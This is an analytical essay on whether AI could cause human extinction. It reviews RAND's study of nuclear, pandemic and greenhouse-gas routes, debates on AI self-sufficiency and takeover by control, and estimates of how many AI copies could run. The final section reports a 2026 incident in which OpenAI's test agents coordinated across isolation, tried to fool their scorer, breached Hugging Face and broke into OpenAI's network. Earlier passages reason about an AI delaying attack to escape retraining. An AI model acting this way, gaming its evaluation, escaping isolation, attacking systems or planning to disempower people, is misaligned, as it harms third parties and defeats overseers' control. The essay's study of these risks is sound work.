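A commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet disagrees with RAND's judgement. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* reports that the commission put both nuclear conflict with famine and malicious use of AI in its highest category, for threats that could cause human extinction this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that both remain unlikely. The commission sorted hundreds of threats by how much harm they might do, which is a looser test than whether a nuclear war would produce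 enough soot to cause extinction, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a potential extinction threat.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the RAND researchers also concluded that safeguards in the command systems made it impossible "at present" for an AI to start such a war, but that this could change if governments brought AI into nuclear decisions or an AI gained unauthorized access. The argument from totals does not depend on those safeguards, since it assumes that every warhead goes off.

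RAND's result depends on the size of the nuclear stockpile, which can change. Countries held about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and that peak, and argues that a far larger industrial base could enlarge nuclear arsenals by a similar factor. At the 100 square kilometres per warhead assumed above, a hundred times today's stockpile would cover more than 90% of the world's ice-free land. The result therefore holds for an AI that takes over the world as it is now, but is much weaker evidence about one that has had decades to build.

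### Disease

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and the survivors would number at least a hundred times that many.

The team still considered disease a plausible extinction threat because they thought an attacker might be able to get closer to 100%. In the passages The Sociable quotes, they say they could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but could not rule it out. They thought the main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening.

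A little arithmetic shows why isolation matters so much. If a share $a$ of the population catches the disease and a share $f$ of those people die, the number of survivors is

$$N(1 - a f).$$

If a disease infected 99.9% of 8.2 billion people, raising its fatality rate $f$ from 99% to 99.99% would cut the number of survivors from about 90 million to 9 million. Raising $f$ to 100% would still leave 8.2 million, because those people were never infected. Beyond a certain point, a higher fatality rate barely changes the number of survivors, which then depends on how many people avoid infection in refuges.

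People in refuges would also be better placed to recover. If 99.99% of people die everywhere, a city of 100,000 is left with ten survivors, who may not be able to feed themselves or find one another. On an island that the disease never reached, families would still have each other, their boats and their gardens. If 800,000 people survived, the species' prospects could therefore depend heavily on how they were distributed.

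An AI would have to deal with the isolated communities afterwards, one at a time, the task that took so much of the money on Santiago, while the society that had supplied its electricity and spare parts was collapsing. The Los Angeles Times points out that even in RAND's scenario, people, not an autonomous AI, oversee and carry out the attack.

An attacker also needs more than knowledge. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that published designs for chemical weapons have not made them common, because laws and police control the supply chains. The interview appears in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Xing also said that a biological design on paper would more likely fail than work. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in the same article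 that a much more intelligent system might trick a person into doing the physical work. The AI would then not need a body, but the work would be just as likely to go wrong.

### Warming

The RAND team did not think ordinary climate change was an extinction threat, even if an AI sped it up, because people would move to places that remained habitable, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

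Three hundred million tonnes is small by industrial standards. The world makes more than 400 million tonnes of plastic a year and emits 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide about every three days. Spread over the whole planet, including the oceans, 300 million tonnes is about 6 kilograms per hectare, which is within the range for a single application of ant bait.

Ant bait works only where somebody puts it, and distributing it took most of the fire ant programmes' money. Wind spreads a long-lived greenhouse gas through the whole atmosphere wherever it is released. The required mass depends only on the size of the atmosphere and how hot it has to get, so it is the same for 80 people as for 8 billion, and living somewhere remote offers no extra protection. The AI also doesn't have to generate the heat, as it would with waste heat, because the gas traps heat from the Sun.

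RAND's researchers called this scenario, considered without AI, "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but they admitted that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The gases already exist and the physics is well understood, so a more intelligent agent would have little to discover. It would still need a very large chemical industry that nobody stopped.

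Production on that scale would be harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. Plastic production took about 70 years to grow from 2 million to 400 million tonnes a year, with customers paying for all of it. An AI would have to build a similar industry for a product with hardly any buyers at that scale, and keep its purpose secret.

Secrecy would be difficult because the gas would spread to monitoring stations around the world. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported unexplained emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas. Within about a year they had traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Releasing 300 million tonnes over a decade would average 30 million tonnes a year, more than 2,000 times as much. People would almost certainly notice, and because the oceans warm slowly, they would have some time to act before the worst of the heat arrived.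 But they would have to act early, because gas already released would stay in the air for centuries.

RAND's researchers expected a capable adversary to combine the three routes. Each route could then leave more survivors than it could if used alone, provided different people survived each one. For example, an isolated island may escape a disease but not a famine. The researchers also thought a small surviving population might be viable and still die out, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

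### Four things the AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues identified four capabilities without which they thought any such attempt would fail:

1. The AI must have the objective of causing extinction.
2. It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It must be able to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
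4. It must be able to carry on without people, since killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

Greater intelligence helps most directly with persuasion and concealment. Control of physical systems also depends on what people have built and connected to computers, and survival without people depends on whether machines can do the maintenance. One of the podcast guests whose arguments Koçak and colleagues mapped argued that some people would survive a collapse but an AI that still relied on human infrastructure would not.

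The objective is the most disputable item on the list. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for the ones his team studied, since nobody would make hundreds of millions of tonnes of those gases by mistake. But an AI that overheated the planet with its factories would not need that objective. Sienicki and Sienicki also assume that a system need not be hostile to be dangerous, and look at how human use, dependence on AI and poor safeguards might combine. The finding that intent is required therefore covers three routes and may not apply to others.

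A list of four requirements can also make the danger look smaller than it is. RAND gives no probabilities for them, but suppose, for illustration, that each had a 30% chance of being met. The chance of meeting all four would be 0.8% if they were independent and 30% if they always occurred together. They are probably not independent, because an AI capable enough to run chemical plants without people would probably be good at persuasion too. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

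### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization that campaigns on extinction risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The reply argues that a future AI would not be limited to nuclear weapons, disease and warming, and that the RAND team had tried to predict the plans of something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

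It also argues that RAND asked the wrong question about each route. Conquerors rarely take power by killing everyone. They show enough strength that resistance looks pointless, and once in control they can do what they like, by any means and over any period. An AI would therefore need to kill only enough people to take control, and could cause extinction later if it wanted to.

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By its figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about 0.01% of the population, and the country then surrendered. The same share of today's world population would be roughly a million people.

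The example shows that a government can surrender long before most of its people are dead. But killing 0.01% of a population does not guarantee surrender. German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, or 0.09% of the population, seven times the Dutch share, and Britain did not surrender. The German army could not cross the Channel, whereas in the Netherlands it had been fighting on Dutch soil for four days, held much of the country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch surrendered to an occupier that could already govern them, and the 0.01% figure does not include the tanks, troops and aircraft that made this possible.

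An AI would need some equivalent. Studies of military occupation often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, which for 8.2 billion people would be 164 million. Germany occupied the Netherlands with a far lower ratio because Dutch officials and police mostly stayed at their posts. An AI might get people to work for it, or use machines that could each watch many more people than a soldier can, but it would still have to be present in some form almost everywhere. A surrender also covers only people who obey the government that signs it, which excludes the uncontacted peoples of the Amazon.

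The Observatory is right that eliminating humanity would be much easier for an AI that had taken control. It would not have to hide a chemical industry, because nobody could shut the industry down. It could have people build the machines that would replace them. It could also use slow methods, such as preventing births, because people could no longer respond.

A commenter defending the Observatory's post goes further, arguing that even with low technology it is "easy to kill off a population" once someone controls it, as many genocides have demonstrated, and that an AI would have billions of years to finish. The occupation of the Netherlands also tests this claim. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews who lived there. Control of the country gave them the Dutch population register, the police and the railways, but the deportations still went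 on for more than two years, and about a quarter of the Jewish population survived, many because other people hid them.

Control made murder on that scale possible, but the killers still had to find, transport and guard their victims. The killing in the Netherlands stopped because the occupier lost the war. Removing the deadline would let an AI spread the same work over a longer time, but it would still have to do all of it and keep control everywhere until it finished.

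Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's AI unable to cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

### Whether critics have to name a strategy

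Some readers of the Observatory's post were unconvinced. One agreed that nobody can reason as a superhuman mind would, but pointed out that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools. The commenter wrote that if RAND had overlooked a way to kill everyone, the obvious first step would be to name one. The commenter also thought the argument about control unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only techniques that could cause extinction.

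The same dispute resurfaced in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction. Soares told CNN that the worry was an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced, rather than one that takes existing weapons. Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence handwaving, and said that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that a claim nobody can disprove is not scientific.

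People on Soares's side often reply that anyone can predict a strong chess program will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. That prediction is sound because it rests on thousands of earlier games, and the rules give both sides the same pieces. There is no such record of superintelligences fighting civilizations, and an AI would start with whatever resources it could get.

However, it is unreasonable to demand a complete plan for extinction, because a detailed and workable one would be dangerous to publish and unfamiliar technology is hard to describe in advance. In 1925, a physicist could not have designed a hydrogen bomb, and would have badly underestimated the weapons of the 1980s by basing the estimate on existing explosives.

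It would be fairer to ask critics which physical limit they expect an AI to overcome, and roughly by how much, because a claim like "it would think of something" can't be measured. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is specific in this way about nuclear weapons. It ties the size of arsenals to the size of industry, and how fast industry could grow is at least partly measurable.

Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports an MIT Technology Review contributor's view that present-day AI has no realistic way to kill everyone. This is compatible with RAND's conclusions, because the RAND team gave their imagined AI capabilities that no current system has. Moon, one of the RAND authors, has since worked on a way to watch for danger without guessing the AI's final plan. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), which he wrote with Geist, Meyer and colleagues, derives three indicators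 of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

RAND and the Observatory also disagree about policy. Vermeer opposes halting AI development to avoid an uncertain catastrophe, because people care a great deal about AI's benefits. The Observatory calls waiting to see "quite irresponsible". Vermeer does recommend cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would make each route harder for any attacker, human or AI, and adopting them doesn't require knowing what a superintelligence would want.

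## Whether an AI could keep itself running without people

AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity much more directly than people depend on ants, since people would still be alive a week after every ant died. For this reason, RAND's researchers thought an AI would have to be able to keep running without people before it could kill the last of them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about business, that data centres and power grids need daily maintenance as well as new construction.

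### The argument that killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. A writer for AI Impacts, a research group studying the long-term effects of AI, considered what would happen to the AI in the years after such an extinction.

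Without people, power stations would have no operators, and nobody would make replacements for broken parts. The chips in data centres last about five to seven years. Making more depends on one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few companies at each step, scattered across several countries. Much of the know-how is in engineers' heads, and other organizations have found it hard to copy. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too.

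Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, gives an example of how much this unwritten knowledge matters. In his debate with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories.

A superintelligence might learn the work faster. AI Impacts replies that it would still have to test its skills before relying on them. Suppose that running the whole supply chain takes 10,000 separate skills, and that the AI has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right without practice. Its chance of getting all of them right is

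$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about one in 22,000. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be 99.999% sure of each. Testing would fix this, but people would find it much easier to notice an AI practising chip manufacture or running its own power grid than to notice that it was lying about its goals.

The calculation is too strict, because a mistake in a chip factory stops production without destroying the AI. The AI could keep trying for as long as its existing chips and power lasted. A commenter on the AI Impacts post raised a similar objection, agreeing that an AI would need people for more than zero days but saying they thought the post exaggerated the difficulties because its author had not tried to solve them from the AI's side.

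The argument also does not apply to an AI that does not care whether it survives. AI Impacts acknowledges this and compares it to murder-suicide. An AI could also overestimate its skills, kill everyone and then break down.

### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

One scenario assumes that everyone has suddenly died, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, and each chip they connect runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. The AI has no deadline, so it can take as long as it needs to learn to make new chips.

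A critic of this scenario replied that power grids would fail within days and generators within weeks or months, leaving the AI without electricity to rebuild anything. The scenario's proponent answered that it included solar panels to supply that electricity. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could rewire them using car batteries and other common parts. The critic, who had overlooked the panels, agreed that an AI with its own power supply could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

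The exchange settled less than it seems to, because solar power answers only one of the objections. The parts wear out at very different rates:

| Part | How long it lasts | What scavenging supplies | What making new ones takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | about 30 years, with slowly falling output | far more than the AI needs at first | glass, metals and purified silicon, or a simpler type of panel |
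| AI chips | 5–7 years according to AI Impacts, decades according to the scenario's proponent | millions in data centres, and weaker ones in homes | an entire chip industry |
| Batteries | very roughly 10–15 years | car batteries | mines and chemical plants |
| Robots | days to months between repairs | motors, gears and cameras | a workshop for crude ones, precision factories for good ones |

Electricity looks like the smallest problem. A data-centre chip and its share of the server use about 1.5 kilowatts, and a rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip needs about 20 panels. The world has over two terawatts of solar capacity, enough to run well over 100 million such chips, and the robots would only have to connect a small part of it.

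Chips are harder because the AI can't replace them at first. Suppose they fail at random after an average of $L$ years. A stock of $G$ chips then shrinks to $G_{\min}$ after

$$t = L \ln\frac{G}{G_{\min}}$$

years. If the AI starts with 10 million chips and needs at least 10,000 to keep its project going, it has 41 years when $L$ is six, and 207 years when $L$ is 30. The logarithm that made the last goats so expensive to find works in the AI's favour here, since the last few thousand chips take a long time to fail. Real chips also age, so a whole batch might wear out at about the same time, but the AI could keep spares switched off.

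How much those chips could do is uncertain. If one chip can run one human-level AI, 10,000 chips could do the work of 10,000 engineers. But some people expect that controlling one robot well will take 10,000 chips. In that case, 10 million chips could control only 1,000 robots, and the rebuilding might stall.

The robots may be the weakest part of the scenario. Its proponent notes that students have built fingerless, remotely controlled robots that can cook a meal, for about $20,000. But a robot that another robot builds from scrap will probably be worse than its builder. Suppose each robot in the first generation builds three more before it breaks down, and robots in each later generation build 20% fewer than those in the one before. Successive generations then build an average of 3, 2.4, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.98 new robots each. Starting from two robots, the generations grow to about 52 robots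 and then shrink.

This decline is avoidable, since people have for over two centuries used crude machine tools to make more accurate ones. The AI would have to do the same before its first robots wore out, and if it had only two, a few accidents could stop it. With 1,000 working robots, which one factory might have, it could lose some and continue.

The AI would eventually have to make chips. The scenario's proponent thinks a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than today's, which companies designed to produce chips cheaply. The most advanced factories print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light machines that hardly anyone can build. An electron beam can draw even finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but it is too slow for any company to make chips in bulk that way. An AI with no competitors could fill huge warehouses with millions of these electron-beam machines.

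This would simplify one step. The AI would still need very pure silicon, chemicals and gases, and hundreds of other steps would all have to work. In 2021, a hobbyist, Sam Zeloof, used second-hand equipment to make a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his garage, whereas a leading AI chip has around 100 billion.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the AI can make useful chips before the old ones fail. The critic at one point guessed that rebuilding an industry capable of sustaining robot production would take 300 to 3,000 years. That is longer than the 207 years in the optimistic chip calculation, so the AI would run out of working chips first. If rebuilding took 30 years, the AI would probably succeed. Nobody has tried to rebuild a chip industry from scrap, so both figures are guesses. Starting with two robots would be a large and unnecessary risk for an AI that could wait for a working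 robot economy.

### Nanotechnology as a shortcut

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI can keep running without people because it invents a new kind of machine. He expects it to get people who don't know who they are working for to make the first molecular machines. These would build smaller and better machines, about the size of bacteria, that run on sunlight and copy themselves using common elements in the air.

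The idea of building things molecule by molecule with tiny gears and arms comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who set it out in a 1991 thesis. Its appeal is that machines built this way could multiply quickly by copying themselves. If one weighed as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, its descendants would weigh a tonne in total after 60 doublings, or two months at one doubling a day. Bacteria show that machines can copy themselves from simple materials, but nobody has built an artificial version that could replace a factory.

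titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, describes how a group of scientists tried. The author, a computational physicist, tells the story of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and planned to have factories small enough for a desktop on sale by 2030. Its first goal was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. In one early simulation the better of two tool designs failed four times out of five, because the atoms tended to come away with the tool. A later simulation found that it worked every time, which titotal doubts.

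The project's experiments ended sooner. Its only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, had just a few blurry images of the diamond surface after ten months, so it could not have seen whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team then moved to silicon and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. titotal guesses that at the current rate of research, factories of Drexler's kind are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. Supporters' forecasts have been poor. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010.

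Even the desktop factory that the Nanofactory Collaboration proposed would need a supply of fuel-like chemicals, electricity and cooling. It would replace many factories but still depend on the industry that supplied it. Yudkowsky's machines would also have to gather their own energy and materials, which is a harder design problem.

Another essay, *Contra EY* (EY is Yudkowsky), argues that no amount of intelligence would let an AI skip trial and error. Its author points out that the Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, that mass production took another 23, and that 40 years passed between Einstein's theory of relativity and the atomic bomb. The author expects an AI to need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

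These intervals depend heavily on when one starts counting. Nobody could have built an atomic bomb from relativity alone. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later, after the United States had made it a priority. Much of the delay in the essay's other examples also came from waiting for money, materials or interest, and a determined AI might shorten those waits.

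Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, against critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve that problem without a planet-sized computer. *Contra EY* replies that AlphaFold 2 could not predict how proteins combine with one another or with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can often do both. But it learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so its success doesn't show that an AI could design new molecular machines without experiments.

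The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told titotal that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not how fast humans do research. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance they could build some kind of powerful nanofactory. titotal agreed that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria was very likely possible, but expected experiments to slow the AI down. It would have to work at human speed if it hired people, and people would have to build any automated laboratory first, which would probably take more than a few years.

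Kokotajlo answered that superintelligences directing an obedient nation could have such a laboratory in a year or two. titotal thought that somebody in the nation would warn the rest of the world. An AI that could keep a whole country obedient would already have won most of the conflict, so in Kokotajlo's scenario nanotechnology would let the AI stop depending on people after it had taken power over them. It is much less plausible that an AI with only an internet connection could use nanotechnology to kill everyone by surprise.

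### Letting people build the robots

An AI could also wait while people automated the economy for their own reasons. It would not have to hide its tests of whether machines can run industry without people, because companies would pay for them. For example, a robot that could run a chip factory at night would be profitable long before it was dangerous. The AI would also need only part of the economy, since it has no use for farms, cinemas or most hospitals.

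Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR calls the end of this process self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories, power stations and robots to keep growing in number after every human has died. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible within five to ten years. In her debate with Lee, she puts the chance at more than 50% within ten years. Lee puts it at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

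Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra notes that companies already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and thinks their main weakness is poor control, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and heal when cut, whereas a robot may need repair after a few days of use. Lee has also seen simpler machines spread slowly. He once wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company that makes them had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere.

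In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) agrees with Cotra on hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remotely controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have used such machines for surgery and underwater construction. So a machine with a competent operator can already do skilled work. Binder also reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

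That calculation assumes that the robot can do the person's job all day without breaking down, which Lee doubts. But frequent breakdowns matter less if robots can do the repairs. Even if each robot needs ten hours of maintenance by another robot every week, that leaves plenty of time for other work. If only people can repair the robots, the AI still needs people, however many robots it has.

### How long 100 million robots would take

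Suppose there are 10,000 useful robots and the AI needs 100 million. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 13.3,$$

which takes about 13 years at one doubling a year and under seven years at two. Starting with 100,000 robots would save 3.3 doublings. If a robot works nearly all the hours in a year, 100 million of them would put in as many hours as about 440 million people with full-time jobs.

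Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion robots. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million in that time would mean doubling the number every 9 to 18 months. People who expect an industrial explosion give similar estimates of how fast production could grow. Lee disagrees with them mostly about when a good enough robot will exist.

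A longer and more technical version of Binder's argument, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow from US government data on what each industry buys from the others. Let $x$ be the list of every industry's yearly output. If nobody consumes anything, all output goes to supplies for other industries, replacement of worn-out equipment, or new equipment:

$$x = Ax + Dx + g\,Bx.$$

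Here $A$ gives the supplies that each dollar of output requires, $D$ the replacements, and $B$ the stock of equipment. The calculation finds the largest growth rate $g$ at which every industry gets what it needs. In an economy that made only one product, $100 of equipment might produce $70 of new equipment a year while $10 of the old wore out. The economy would then grow at 60% a year and double in about 14 months.

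The doubling time lengthens as the calculation includes more costs:

| Costs included, each added to those above | Factories staffed day and night, with normal downtime | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and chips replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 12 months | 7 months |
| Equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 14 months | 9 months |
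| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

At 14 months per doubling, 13.3 doublings take about 15.5 years. Doubling twice a year would require better production methods than those of 2017, and Binder expects an automated economy to find them. The number of robots could also grow faster than the rest of the economy at first, because existing factories could switch to making them. In Binder's model of the transition, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

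These figures describe how fast an economy could grow once machines can do every job, but not when that will happen. The data also come from an economy full of experienced workers, and they include how much a factory spends on electronics but not what its engineers know. In the fastest-growing version of this economy, data centres make up only 0.5% of output, so even a tenfold rise in the cost of chips and robots would only slow growth, though losing the ability to make chips would eventually stop it.

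Some people think that some tasks will be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a good answer about growth, but it doesn't show that an AI could keep itself running without people. An AI that killed everyone while people still did one task in 20 would leave those tasks undone, and some of them would probably be essential.

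### Who would have to stay alive

Automation might therefore reduce the number of people an AI needs long before it can replace them all. Cotra suggested that a thousand people with cameras and earpieces might be enough, with the AI telling them what to do. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because people have to be on site for jobs such as working at a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole. He expects such an arrangement to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Kokotajlo described a similar arrangement in a conversation with Luisa Rodriguez, in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

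If Lee's figure is right, more than 99% of humanity could die and an AI would still have the workers it needed, provided they survived in the right places and kept working. Because the AI would depend on these workers, it would have a reason to keep them and the people who supplied their food alive, but not necessarily anyone else. It would also have a reason to disempower humanity rather than wipe it out, at least until the workers had built their own replacements.

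An AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to delay an attack by years or decades. But during the delay, people might discover its goals, retrain it or replace it with a newer system, and a rival AI might act first. This is also when people could most easily stop it, because they would still run the power stations and chip factories.

AI's dependence on people protects them only until machines can maintain and reproduce themselves, and no known physical law prevents that. Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well after AI has become barely self-sufficient, when every country relies entirely on an automated military and people can contribute nothing useful to any physical task. She thinks AI systems could then take over trivially if they wanted to. By that time, people would have built and paid for most of what the AI needed.

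## The Hugging Face incident: what copying and coordination add

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once if it has enough chips and electricity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks this could make AI dangerous even if no system ever became more intelligent than a skilled person. He made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, so his argument covers disempowerment as well as extinction. He assumes that the AI systems would work together, and leaves aside why they would attack people.

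### How many copies there could be

Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a day or a year. Karnofsky imagined that the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train, and use 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run it for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years},$$

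or run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. He expected the copies to earn money to rent more chips, and to find ways of running more copies on each chip.

Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by Cotra, written before anyone could measure how much computation a system that does such work uses. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. At 35 tokens a second, that is between a thirtieth and a fifth of the computing rate Karnofsky assumed for running such a system. His training figure of 10³⁰ operations may also be too high, because AI systems already do a good deal of remote work after training runs that, on published estimates, took less than a thousandth of that.

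If the system he had in mind took 10²⁷ operations to train, his division would give about 300,000 copies running for a year instead of 300 million. Also using the amount of compute needed to run GPT-5 would raise that to between 1.5 million and 9 million.

One can also estimate the number of copies from the many chips that now serve customers, instead of from the training run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in September 2025. A person thinking in words for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure GPT-5's output equalled that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do a software task that takes a person an hour, which implies that it did the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gives about 7 million "digital workers",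 with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

The number of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had roughly 17 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could together run a leading open model at 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 14 million copies working on long tasks or 570 million answering short questions. Capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate it would be enough for more than 300 million copies on long tasks in about two and a half years.

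Karnofsky's number therefore looks reachable, though these are all the newest Nvidia chips in the world, not one company's, and most already have customers. Epoch AI thinks demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, so an AI that wanted millions of copies for its own purposes would have to outbid people for the chips or take them unnoticed.

### What the agents did

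Karnofsky suggests that copies could email each other, but says little else about how they would coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that take actions on a computer) found their own way to coordinate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning, and describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

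OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test whether they could break into various pieces of software. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. But one agent, stuck on an impossible task, worked out how to leave a request for help in a system that others also used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

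The impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in it cannot be broken into in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI's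 scorer never checked the record for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The harm was entirely digital. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines. They obtained some private data, though company co-founder Thomas Wolf says in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that they stole nothing critical. The agents later broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

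### How well they worked together

Karnofsky had to assume coordination, and the incident makes that assumption more plausible. Nobody told the agents to cooperate across tasks, and OpenAI had tried to prevent it, yet they soon divided the work among themselves. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. The assigning agent had taken over from an earlier one, which was running out of budget and wrote up its findings for its successor.

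The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, such as using a "hold" to ask others to wait, and eventually used digital signatures to prove who had written a message. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the rest. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. They think the group reached some results that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone.

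Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, often after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few left because they judged it unethical, and OpenAI says that some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of one model can therefore make different choices when they have seen different things, though most of these agents made the same one.

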